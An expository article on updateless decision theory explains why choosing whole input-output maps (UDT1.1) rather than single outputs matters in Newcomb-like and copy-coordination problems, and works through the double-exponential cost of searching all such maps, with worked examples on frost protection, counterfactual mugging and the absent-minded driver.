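# Lookup tables and programs as objects of choice in decision theory: the cost of maximising over all input-output maps

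## Choosing an action, a map or a program

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most of the subject concerns how to rank options, including which beliefs to rely on and what counts as a consequence of an act. A less familiar question is what the options are. An agent can choose a single act for its current situation. It can also choose a complete rule that fixes what it will do in every situation it might meet, and then follow that rule. If it is a program or can write one, it can choose a program and let that program act. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does when others predict or copy the agent, or when choosing takes more time than the agent has.

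The question comes largely from updateless decision theory, a family of proposals that Wei Dai began publishing on the forum LessWrong in 2009. The agent chooses an output in the first version, UDT1, and a whole rule for mapping inputs to outputs in the revision, UDT1.1.

### Inputs, outputs, maps and programs

Suppose a machine protects a garden from frost. Each evening it receives a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and either covers the plants or leaves them uncovered. The forecast is its input, and "cover" or "leave" is its output. In general, an agent's input is all the information it can use when it acts, including its memory.

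Decision theorists rank outputs by expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an output is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability it would have if the agent gave that output. Suppose covering the plants lowers utility by 10, frost on uncovered plants lowers it by 100, and a forecast of one degree means a 70 per cent chance of frost. Covering the plants then has an expected utility of −10 and leaving them uncovered has one of −70, so the machine covers them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the main rival theories of rational choice as different readings of the words "if the agent gave that output".

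This calculation picks one output for one received input. The machine could instead pick an input-output map, a function that assigns one output to every possible input. If forecasts run in whole degrees from −20 to 39, a map consists of sixty decisions, and the machine acts on the one for the forecast it receives. The standard term for a map in research on artificial agents is "policy". In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), a policy is a function from the whole history of an agent's actions and observations to its next action, or, in a second version, from its current memory state to an action. Because the input includes the history or the memory, a single map can describe a multi-stage plan in which each move depends on what happened before.

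A map specifies which output goes with each input, but not how to compute it. A program is a finite text that a machine can run, and many programs compute the same map. One is a lookup table, which stores all sixty decisions separately and reads off the one for the given input. Another is a single line: cover if the forecast is below three degrees, otherwise leave. A third might simulate the night's weather for an hour and produce the same sixty answers. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell these programs apart, but they differ in length, running time and what a reader would find in their text.

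### Newcomb's problem

The chance of frost does not depend on how the machine chooses. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example of a situation that does depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has otherwise left B empty.

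Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has gone and taking A adds $1,000 whatever B contains. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, recommends taking only B. The chance of the million is 99 per cent given that the agent takes only B and 1 per cent given that it takes both, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively.

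Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend B alone, but for a different reason. In their functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Because the predictor has an accurate model of the same function, the agent treats the prediction as varying with its choice, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must give the same answer to a sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many in the online "rationality community" take FDT and its variants very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the orthodox verdict for a variant with two transparent boxes, which is that taking both is rational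 because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million.

FDT awkwardly requires the agent to imagine its own function returning an output that, mathematically, it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent instead estimates how well it would fare if it decided by each of a set of candidate functions, then imitates the best. They found that this gains nothing in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examines the function the agent actually has, which searches the candidates but is not one of them. For the prediction to match its act, the agent must imagine the predictor treating its actual function as though it behaved like the chosen candidate, which again means supposing something mathematically impossible.

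### UDT1

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an agent's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of bits, X, that holds all of its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string, Y. Dai also represented the world as a program, or as a list of programs P1, P2 and so on if the agent is unsure which world it is in. At some point, a world-program calls S, or something else that always gives the same answers as S, as a subroutine. The agent's choice of output therefore determines how those programs run.

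To find itself inside a world-program, the agent needs its own source code. No program can contain a plain copy of its full text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers solve this by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The program has two parts, a set of instructions and a stored quotation of them. When it runs, the instructions write out the quotation twice, once as plain text and once inside quotation marks, which produces the program's complete text. The program can then inspect that text or compare it with other programs, like any other string.

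McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set the theory out formally. An execution history is a record of everything one world-program does when it runs, and E stands for a sequence of such histories, one for each program. U(E) is the utility of that sequence to the agent. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. Once an input X has arrived, UDT1 computes for every possible output Y

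EU(Y; X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and returns the output for which this sum is largest.

Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition". The theory depends heavily on M but does not specify it. McAllister requires only that the probabilities for each pair of X and Y be non-negative and add up to one, and says that Dai does not discuss how M produces them.

The agent needs something like M because of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation that one has not had time to carry out. An agent may have the complete text of a world-program and still not know what the program will do, just as a person may not know what 6288 + 1048 is before adding the numbers. Standard probability theory does not help, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of one from the start. Dai described logical uncertainty as an open problem in 2009,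 and according to LessWrong's reference entry on *updateless decision theory*, it still lacks a proper formal treatment.

UDT1 is called "updateless" because the agent does not use X to revise its probabilities for the different ways the world might have gone. Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the agent is asked to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money, because it can no longer win the $10,000. UDT1 still gives the tails branch a weight of one half. With a perfect predictor, giving is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100 either way, so UDT1 hands over the money.

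A comment beneath *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a closely related rule. Suppose the agent's creator had had the time and computing power to fill in a lookup table with the best output for every input the agent might encounter. Given an input X, the agent should return the output the table would have listed for X. The creator would need to consider the table as a whole, while UDT1 works out only the entry for the input it has received. Dai at first assumed that the two approaches were equivalent.

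### The two copies

In 2010 Dai found a case in which it does not. An agent learns that someone has just copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or B, with no contact between them. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 on input "1" and has to work out what its own choice of A implies about copy 2's choice. Suppose it implies that copy 2 also chooses A. Nothing in the problem distinguishes A from B, so choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both outputs are worth nothing. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By the same symmetry, choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both outputs are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one output, so it breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and returns A. Copy 2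 has the same code and goes through the same steps, so it also returns A, and neither copy gets anything.

Tossing coins independently would help somewhat, because the copies would then differ half the time, for an expected $5 each. But they can differ every time by using their numbers, as a list of the four possible maps shows.

| Map | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
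| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

Dai had been thinking about copies for some years. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, a mailing-list message, had already put two copies of one subject before a choice of options. He concluded that the case called for game theory, because two people were making decisions that interact, even though they were copies with the same preferences. UDT1.1 takes a different course and has the agent choose among the rows of the table. In McAllister's statement of it, M takes a map f in place of an input and an output, so that M(f, E) is the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The algorithm computes

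EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

for every map f that it might be implementing. It finds the map f\* with the largest sum and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X).

The first stage doesn't use the input, so both copies do the same calculation, find f3 and f4 tied for best, and break the tie the same way, say in favour of f3. Each copy then looks up its own number in f3, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. M also has much less to do under UDT1.1 in this problem. Given a complete map, the outcome can be found by running the game, and neither copy has to guess how the other's choice depends on its own.

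McAllister objected, in a forum discussion of the problem, that UDT1 can succeed as it stands, because M is unspecified and a designer is free to choose it. A designer could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will output B whatever copy 1 picks, and make copy 2 certain that copy 1 will output A whatever copy 2 picks. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both collect their money, although each has considered only the output for its own number.

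Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, called this cheating. He said the chosen M already contains the solution, since it fixes copy 2's output at B while copy 1 deliberates and copy 1's output at A while copy 2 deliberates. Anyone free to choose M this way could show that UDT1 makes the best choice in any problem, or the worst. McAllister then tried to narrow M down by conditions that do not mention the right answer. For each output, M should assign probability 1 to a single history. It should also correctly predict what the agent will actually receive, and what would happen if someone intervened on one output and left everything else alone. He checked the cases and found that only two versions of M meet these conditions, one for each winning map. Nesov still objected that an agent that cannot tell which of the two is right should not be certain of either, and that M is supposed to be a general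 method for estimating how programs run, so it should not be fitted to a particular game.

McAllister granted that a designer would still need a tie-breaking rule to pick one of the two, which concedes most of the point. He did show that UDT1's formula does not rule out success. But in his example the designer chooses a winning map for both copies before either starts to deliberate, whereas in UDT1.1 the agent makes that choice.

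The same trouble can arise without a tie like the one between f3 and f4. The LessWrong entry on *updateless decision theory* has an example with a single best map. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and asks the agent to name either $10 or $20. The agent receives the sum it names if a simulation shows that it would have named the same sum had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise it receives nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares the maps, finds that "$20 on either side" is worth $20, and names $20. A UDT1 agent may not. Suppose its M assigns probability q to the simulated twin naming $10, whatever the agent itself does. Naming $10 is then worth 10q and naming $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent names $10 whenever q is above two thirds. The twin has the same M and does the same, so the expectation that it will name $10 is self-fulfilling.

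### Policy selection and functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, adopted the choice of whole maps under the name "policy selection" and traced the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated something similar in 1994. Their main example is a blackmailer who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. He has a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent following causal decision theory would pay, since $100 million is the smaller loss. If the agent has instead settled on a policy of never paying, the blackmailer foresees that it would refuse and never releases the virus.

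They also argue more generally that an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as though it had updated on its observations, whereas an agent that updates cannot always act as the best policy requires. Policy selection therefore does better wherever the two methods differ, provided that comparing policies uses none of the agent's resources. The argument combines two changes, judging options from the standpoint the agent had before its observations and choosing a whole map. In the blackmail case the agent gains from the first change, by judging its options as it would have before the virus appeared, and UDT1 already does this one output at a time. The two-copies problem isolates the effect of choosing a whole map.

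A dispute about FDT concerns how much policy selection adds. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their formulas for actions, but said in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. They added that the difference arises in certain dilemmas with several agents and would not affect their paper. A critic on LessWrong called FDT a downgrade from UDT for this reason, and denied that the difference appears only with several agents. Soares replied that he knew of no case where it appears without some kind of coordination between agents, and that a good deal of what people, himself included, had credited to policy selection comes from refusing to update.

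Cases with one agent are easy to construct, however. Suppose an agent wakes on two successive days, first in a red room and then in a blue one, with no memory of the day before, and wins $100 if it presses different buttons on the two days. Or suppose it wakes only once, and wins if a predictor judges that it would have pressed the other button in a room of the other colour. Both cases have the same structure as the two-copies problem. In response, the paper's defenders gave up the claim about several agents for a weaker one, that policy selection matters only where winning requires something like several instances of the agent to coordinate before they see their inputs. This leaves little to dispute, because anyone who counts one agent under two possible inputs as two instances can accept the weaker claim and still conclude that FDT needs to choose maps.

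*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small-scale form of policy selection, in which a learning agent keeps a set of candidate policies. At each step, the agent computes each candidate's value in the worst environment it considers possible, picks the best candidate and draws its next action from it. The environment may depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. Unlike UDT1.1, the agent repeats the comparison after every observation, with revised beliefs, and it compares only the policies in its set, whereas UDT1.1 has to compare every possible input-output map. There were four maps in the example with two copies, but each additional input multiplies the number of maps by the number of possible outputs.

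## What it costs to maximise over every input-output map

Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and |Y| the number of possible outputs. A map can assign any of the |Y| outputs to each input, independently of the others, so there are |Y|^|X| possible maps. For the two copies, this is 2² = 4. For the machine that guards the garden, with sixty possible forecasts and two outputs, it is 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion maps every second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

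UDT1 does not have this problem. It compares two outputs for tonight's forecast, and would make only 120 evaluations even if it worked through all sixty forecasts one at a time. The problem arose with UDT1.1, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to February 2010. UDT1.1 allows for every possible dependence between the outputs for different inputs, so its list of candidates grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

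### Candidates, tables and evaluations

Besides going through a long list of candidates, the agent has to store at least one map and work out how good each map is.

Specifying one of |Y| outputs takes log₂|Y| bits, so a lookup table for a whole map takes |X| × log₂|Y| bits. A table of L bits can be filled in 2^L ways, so the number of possible tables grows exponentially with length. The frost machine's table is 60 bits long and fits into eight bytes, but finding the best one by enumeration would take decades.

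With richer inputs, even a single table is too long to store. Suppose the machine receives a 100-pixel black-and-white picture of the evening sky instead of the forecast. There are 2^100 such pictures, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a table with one bit for each would not fit on all the computers in the world. The machine could not use the best table even if it did not have to search for it. *Identity and quining in UDT*, a forum post that proposes several replacements for UDT's formula, argues that with large input spaces it makes no sense to maximise over lookup tables or to imagine them running on the agent's hardware.

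The work needed to evaluate a map depends on the problem. For the frost machine, the agent adds sixty terms, one for each forecast. If a predictor simulates the agent on every possible input, the agent has to look up every entry in the table to evaluate the map faithfully. If the world-program runs for a year and the agent has no quicker way to estimate the result, each evaluation takes a year. The total search time is the number of maps multiplied by the time for one evaluation.

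McAllister points out that the search doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the winning map f\* never has to repeat it. A machine that guards a garden for fifty years can use the result of one search on many thousands of evenings. However, storing f\* takes as much memory as the full table unless the map has a shorter description. The agent must also complete the whole search before its first output. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) makes a similar objection to expected-utility planning in general, which is that an agent that fixes its policy in advance uses a lot of resources before it has any evidence that its model of the world is adequate.

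McAllister's formal statement also allows a shorter list. The designer specifies a set of maps that the algorithm might be implementing, given the information it has, and the agent maximises over that set. If the designer includes only a thousand maps, the agent finds the best of those thousand, but the theory provides no rule for choosing which thousand to include.

### Several rounds

Most agents act more than once, and their input each time includes what they have already seen. In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of ten forum posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) worked out how this affects UDT1.1.

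In each of n rounds, the agent takes an action from a set A and then receives an observation from a set O. A policy must specify an action for every string of observations that the agent might have received so far, including the empty string at the start. It needs no separate entries for the agent's past actions, because the policy and the earlier observations determine them.

With two possible observations there is one empty string, two strings of length one, four of length two, and so on up to length n − 1, which makes 2^n − 1 strings altogether. In general the number is (|O|^n − 1)/(|O| − 1). Each string needs an action, so the number of policies is |A| raised to that power. Diffractor rounds the exponent to |O|^n and puts the running time of UDT1.1 at about

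|A|^(|O|^n) × T(n),

where T(n) is the time it takes to evaluate one policy. The table gives the exact counts for two actions and two observations, with the time a computer would need at a billion policies per second.

| Rounds | Strings needing an action | Policies | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2^7 = 128 | under a microsecond |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31 ≈ 2.1 × 10^9 | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 2^63 ≈ 9.2 × 10^18 | 292 years |
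| 7 | 127 | 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^21 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023 ≈ 9 × 10^307 | 3 × 10^291 years |

Mathematicians call this growth double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the game gains a round at the beginning, the agent needs an opening action and, for each possible first observation, a separate policy for the remaining rounds. If there were N policies before, there are now |A| × N^|O|, which is 2N² in the binary case. Each added round roughly squares the number of policies, whereas an ordinary exponential quantity, such as a savings balance at fixed interest, grows by the same factor at every step. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a billion times faster would get through six rounds in nine seconds but need five trillion years for seven.

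The same count appears in research on teams whose members act on separate observations and cannot communicate. Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), and the two copies are a very small team of this kind. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) represents each member's policy as a tree, with an action at every node and a branch for every observation, and arrives at the same formula. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the number of joint policies is one member's count raised to the power of the number of members, so two members with five binary rounds have 2^62.

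Ordinary planning takes much less computation. If the environment responds only to what a single agent actually does, the agent can search forward through possible actions and observations. *Generalized Thompson Sampling* gives the time for this search as proportional to (|A| × |O|)^n. For ten rounds with binary actions and observations, that is about a million steps, compared with 2^1023 policies.

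### Describing the environment

UDT1.1 is meant for environments that may also respond to what the agent would have done. In the most general case, the chance of the next observation can depend on the entire policy, including its entries for strings that never occur. Diffractor counts the numbers needed to specify such an environment: one probability for every combination of a policy, a string of observations so far and a next observation, or about

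|O| × |O|^n × |A|^(|O|^n).

The number of probabilities needed to specify the environment is also doubly exponential. With five binary rounds there are 2^31 policies and 31 strings, and each pair needs its own probability, which makes about 67 billion. An environment that could respond only to the actions the agent had actually taken would need 682 probabilities.

Even in small environments of this kind, agents that learn by trial and error may be unable to learn the best policy. Bell and colleagues studied these environments in 2021 under the name "Newcomb-like decision processes". According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they showed that an agent which learns a value for each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where an agent already following it sees no better action. The best policy may not be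 ratifiable: in Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box but treats the contents as fixed sees taking both as better. This is a reason to evaluate policies directly, even though there are so many of them.

The size of the description matters because the agent must have this information before it starts. In UDT1.1 the information belongs in M, the agent's "mathematical intuition". Diffractor objects that an agent that supposedly never updates still takes in an enormous amount of data about its environment. The data has moved into the statement of the problem, and nobody explains where it came from. Any environment an agent could hope to learn about must have a far shorter description. Dai's world-programs can meet this condition, since a short program can determine billions of probabilities, but those that do make up a tiny part of the general class.

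### One hidden map

Diffractor argues that, without further assumptions, no search method can do much better than checking every policy, even though engineers routinely find good solutions without checking every candidate. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible one to every other agent.

Suppose a predictor has privately written down one output for each of the sixty forecasts. She works out what the frost machine would do on every forecast and pays its owner a million dollars if all sixty outputs match her list. A map that matches on fifty-nine earns nothing, so a failed test rules out only that map. If she instead paid a little for each match, the machine could start with any map, change one output at a time, keep the changes that raised the payment, and have her complete list after 61 tests.

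Computer scientists call the all-or-nothing version Needle and study it in the black-box setting, where a search method can learn about a problem only by submitting candidates and seeing their scores. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) shows that with N candidates, the best possible method needs exactly (N + 1)/2 tests on average against the least favourable hidden candidate. This method tests candidates in random order without repetition.

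If the hidden candidate is equally likely to be any of the N, it is equally likely to be in any position, whatever order a method tests them in, so its average position is (N + 1)/2. No method can therefore do better than this against every hiding place. A method with a fixed order does worse, because the predictor can hide her map at the end of it, and the method must then test nearly all N before it knows the answer.

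For candidates written as strings of L bits, the expected number of tests, (N + 1)/2, is 2^(L−1) + ½. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) credits this bound to Droste, Jansen and Wegener. The bound applies to hill-climbing, evolutionary algorithms and every other method that works by testing candidates. In the game with five binary rounds, the policy table has 31 bits, so the expected number of tests is just over a billion. With ten rounds there are 2^1023 possible tables, and randomising halves the work to about 2^1022 tests.

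The bound holds for a whole class of problems, and only when the searcher doesn't know which member it faces. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) notes that a single known function is trivial to optimise, because some algorithm submits the right answer at once. An agent that can read the environment's description may know which problem it faces. If the predictor's list of sixty outputs appears in the text of the world-program, the agent can copy it out without any tests.

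UDT1.1 allows more than black-box search. McAllister writes that Dai generally assumes that M has complete access to the source code of the world-programs, although the formalism doesn't require this. The hidden-map argument therefore shows that the agent needs to use that access well and can't treat M as a black box that only scores each map.

Access to the source code doesn't guarantee a shortcut, though. A world-program might store only a cryptographic hash of the right map, which lets it check whether a given map is the right one without revealing what that map is. Some known functions appear to work this way. In a fully general environment, reading the description takes no less computation than searching, because the description is doubly exponential in length. Reading helps when the description is short and its structure is visible.

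Research on teams shows how much computation visible structure can save. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) explains that its method avoids the doubly exponential number of joint policies by working with the histories of individual team members, of which there are only exponentially many. A calculation about one history applies to every policy that contains it, and a general-purpose solver handles the combinations. The memory required still grows exponentially, which is much better than doubly exponential growth but soon becomes unmanageable too.

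*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) uses a different regularity. It divides each team into a fixed number of groups and records how many agents in a group follow each policy, but not which ones. The number of joint policies distinguished this way grows only polynomially with the number of agents, provided the number of rounds is fixed. The number of policies for a single representative agent is still doubly exponential.

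Diffractor compares the situation with learning an unknown property of bit strings. If the property could be any function, a learner can infer nothing about unseen strings from the examples it has seen, and it needs roughly as much data as the complete lookup table contains. If the property belongs to a suitably restricted class, a modest number of examples is enough. Diffractor concludes that work on UDT stalled for years because people were implicitly asking for good behaviour in every possible environment. Later posts in the sequence add assumptions. One of these posts, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, reduces the cost for a fixed number of rounds to "a smaller exponential".

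### Infinitely many inputs

All these counts assume that the number of possible inputs is finite. McAllister questioned this assumption in a forum discussion of UDT1.1. An agent's input includes its memory, and the agent can't assume any limit on how much memory it will someday have. It therefore can't assume a limit on the length of its inputs, so there are infinitely many possible inputs.

If there are infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible outputs, there are infinitely many maps, and an agent could not consider them all by working down a list, even with unlimited time. Given any numbered list of maps, one can construct a map whose output differs from the first map's on the first input, from the second map's on the second input, and so on. This new map differs from every map on the list, so no list contains every map.

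McAllister raised the further problem that there may be no best map. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* contains a simple case. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that plans for every computable environment at once, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose such an agent can stop at any step, and that stopping at step n is worth 1 − 1/n (0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100), while never stopping is worth 0. Every policy that stops is worse than one that stops later, so none is best. If the agent compares stopping now with the least upper bound on what it could get by waiting, which is always 1, it will wait forever and get 0.

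*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that a maximum does exist for agents that discount future rewards, so that the distant future counts for very little. The proof treats two policies as close together if they first differ at a late time step. There are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step, so the set of policies is compact. Policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value, so the value is a continuous function on that set. Together, these properties guarantee that some policy attains the highest value. In the stopping problem, the value is not continuous. Policies that stop later and later get closer to the policy of never stopping, but their values approach 1 while the value of never stopping is 0.

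Discounting also allows a finite approximation, since the agent can ignore everything beyond a certain step and lose only a little value. But the approximation may be far too large to compute. If each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, an agent willing to lose one per cent of the greatest possible value has to plan 44 steps ahead. With two actions and two observations, it has 2^(2^44 − 1) policies to choose from.

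The theorem also does not carry over to environments that respond to the whole policy. A predictor could examine the agent at the outset and immediately pay it 1 − 1/n if it would stop at step n, and nothing if it would never stop. Discounting does not affect a payment made in the first step, so two policies that agree for a million steps can still receive very different payments. There is again no best policy, because stopping later always pays more, but never stopping pays nothing.

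### A definition or a procedure

Nesov at first replied to McAllister that infinite sets need not be a difficulty. Any infinite object in a problem statement already has a finite description, and solving the problem means transforming that description into a finite description of the answer. People do this when they use algebra to find the highest point of a curve without checking each of its infinitely many points.

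McAllister agreed, but thought that this didn't fix the formula as Dai had written it. Execution histories may also be infinite, and in UDT1.1 they go only into the functions U and M, whose workings Dai never claimed to explain. But Dai does specify that the algorithm computes an expected utility for every map and takes the largest, which it cannot do with infinitely many maps. McAllister added that UDT1 and UDT1.1 both sum over all sequences of histories, and with infinitely many sequences it isn't obvious that the sum has a value.

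Nesov then answered more generally that the "algorithm" defines what makes a decision optimal but does not prescribe how to compute it. A maximum need not exist. In a contest to define the largest natural number, there is no best entry, and contestants do as well as their resources allow. An agent can sometimes eliminate the infinities by reasoning, and can almost always find a finite approximation that improves with more resources and ingenuity. McAllister accepted this and said he had not known the specification was deliberately incomplete. He still thought that knowing when the infinities can be eliminated and when a good approximation exists would improve it.

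The reply does answer the objection that UDT1.1 must be wrong because nobody could run it. It is sensible to define the best chess move as the one with the best result against perfect play, although no one can find that move by going through every possible game. For the frost machine, covering the plants loses a tenth as much utility as frost damage, so the best map covers them whenever the chance of frost is above 10 per cent. The machine can find that map by comparing sixty probabilities with this threshold, without searching all 2^60 maps.

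If there is no maximum expected utility, the definition has to be changed. It still ranks any two maps whose expected utilities exist, so one could ask for a map whose expected utility is within a small margin of the least upper bound. Someone has to choose that margin, and in the stopping problem a smaller margin requires a longer wait.

Treating the formula only as a definition also loses part of what UDT1.1 achieved. Both f3 and f4 are optimal for the two copies, and the definition does not choose between them, whereas the shared tie-break did. Suppose each copy uses a shortcut that depends on its number, and copy 1 arrives at f3 while copy 2 arrives at f4. Each correctly follows an optimal map, but both return A and get nothing. An approximation to UDT1.1 therefore has to preserve some of the original procedure, in particular a shared stage of reasoning that doesn't depend on the input.

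The definition also leaves out the time and computation the agent spends thinking. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about AIXI, whose ideal policy maximises expected reward without accounting for the agent's computation. An agent with limited resources also has to choose which calculations to do and which results to keep. If the frost machine takes until morning to find the best map, the plants will have spent the night uncovered, even though the map's value was calculated as if the machine would answer in the evening.

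## When each input can be solved on its own

Ordinary expected-utility reasoning never requires a search over all input-output maps. A short identity explains why the frost machine can choose its response to each forecast separately and still end up with the best of its 2^60 maps.

### Moving the maximum inside the average

Let p(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let f(x, y) be the expected utility of giving output y after receiving x. For the frost machine, f(1 degree, leave) is −70. An agent that follows a map g can expect E[f(x, g(x))], the sum over all inputs of p(x) × f(x, g(x)). If p(x) is the same for every map, then

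max over g of E[f(x, g(x))] = E[max over y of f(x, y)].

On the left, the agent picks a whole map before any input arrives. On the right, it waits for the input and then picks the best output for that input alone.

To prove this, let g be any map. For each input x, f(x, g(x)) is at most the maximum of f(x, y) over y. Multiplying by p(x) and adding over all inputs shows that the left side is no larger than the right. Now let g\* be a map that gives each x an output maximising f(x, y). A map may combine outputs in any way, so g\* is one of the candidates on the left. Its expected utility equals the right side, so the left side is no smaller than the right, and the two are equal.

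Suppose the machine can receive only three forecasts, all equally likely: −5 degrees with a 95 per cent chance of frost, 1 degree with a 70 per cent chance and 10 degrees with a 2 per cent chance. Covering the plants scores −10 each time, and leaving them uncovered has expected scores of −95, −70 and −2. The best outputs are cover, cover and leave, which average about −7.3, and none of the eight possible maps does better. If the machine had to give the same output for every forecast, its best choice would be to always cover, which scores −10, so the forecast is worth about 2.7.

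The agent needs |Y| evaluations to choose an output for the input it has received, or |X| × |Y| for the complete map, instead of |Y|^|X|. It doesn't need to know p(x), because p(x) multiplies the value of every output for x by the same factor. An agent that updates on the input gives the other inputs no weight, which does no harm in ordinary problems because those inputs don't affect this choice.

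The proof requires that the payoff after x depend on the map only through its entry for x, and that the map not affect which inputs arrive. If either condition fails, changing one entry could alter the terms for other inputs, so the best entries chosen separately might not form the best map.

The second assumption seems to fail whenever an agent acts more than once, because its first action influences what it sees later. An agent that remembers everything can solve this problem by working backwards. In the last round the history is settled, so the agent can find the best final output for each history separately. It then replaces each final decision with the value of its best output, and does the same for the round before. This method, called backward induction or dynamic programming, works if the environment responds only to what the agent actually does.

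### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the environment also responds to what the agent would have done. In a version with smaller sums than the one in the first section, the predictor asks the agent for $10 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10 on tails.

No map can change the probabilities of heads and tails. But the payoff after heads depends on the map's entry for tails, so f(heads, y) has no definite value until that entry is filled in. An agent that ignores this refuses to pay and has an expected gain of zero. Before the toss, the map that pays on tails has an expected gain of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

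The agent can still choose the entry for tails separately if it adds up every payoff that depends on that entry, including the money it receives on heads. Paying is then worth $45 and refusing $0. The entry for heads affects nothing. This method also works when the predictor is unreliable. If she is right with probability r, paying is worth 50r − 5 dollars and refusing is worth 50 − 50r dollars, so paying is better when r is above 0.55.

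More generally, suppose the expected utility of every map g is a sum of terms h(x, g(x)), one for each input x. The proof then works with h(x, y) in place of p(x) × f(x, y), and the agent can maximise each term separately. A UDT1 agent does this when it evaluates a single output using the probabilities it had before it received the input. Counterfactual mugging therefore gives an agent a reason not to update, but doesn't require it to search through whole maps.

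### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a problem in which the entries cannot be solved separately. A driver comes to junction X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to junction Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for a payoff of 1. The junctions look identical, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

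If he has nothing else to go on, he has one input and two maps. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. To get 4 he would have to behave differently in two situations that he cannot tell apart. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he expects

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A deterministic map can achieve the same result if the input supplies the randomness. Suppose each junction has a sign showing 1, 2 or 3. The numbers are equally likely, unrelated to the road, and drawn afresh each time. The driver now has three possible inputs and eight possible maps, and a map's value depends only on how many of its entries are EXIT.

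| EXIT entries | Number of maps | Chance of exiting at a junction | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

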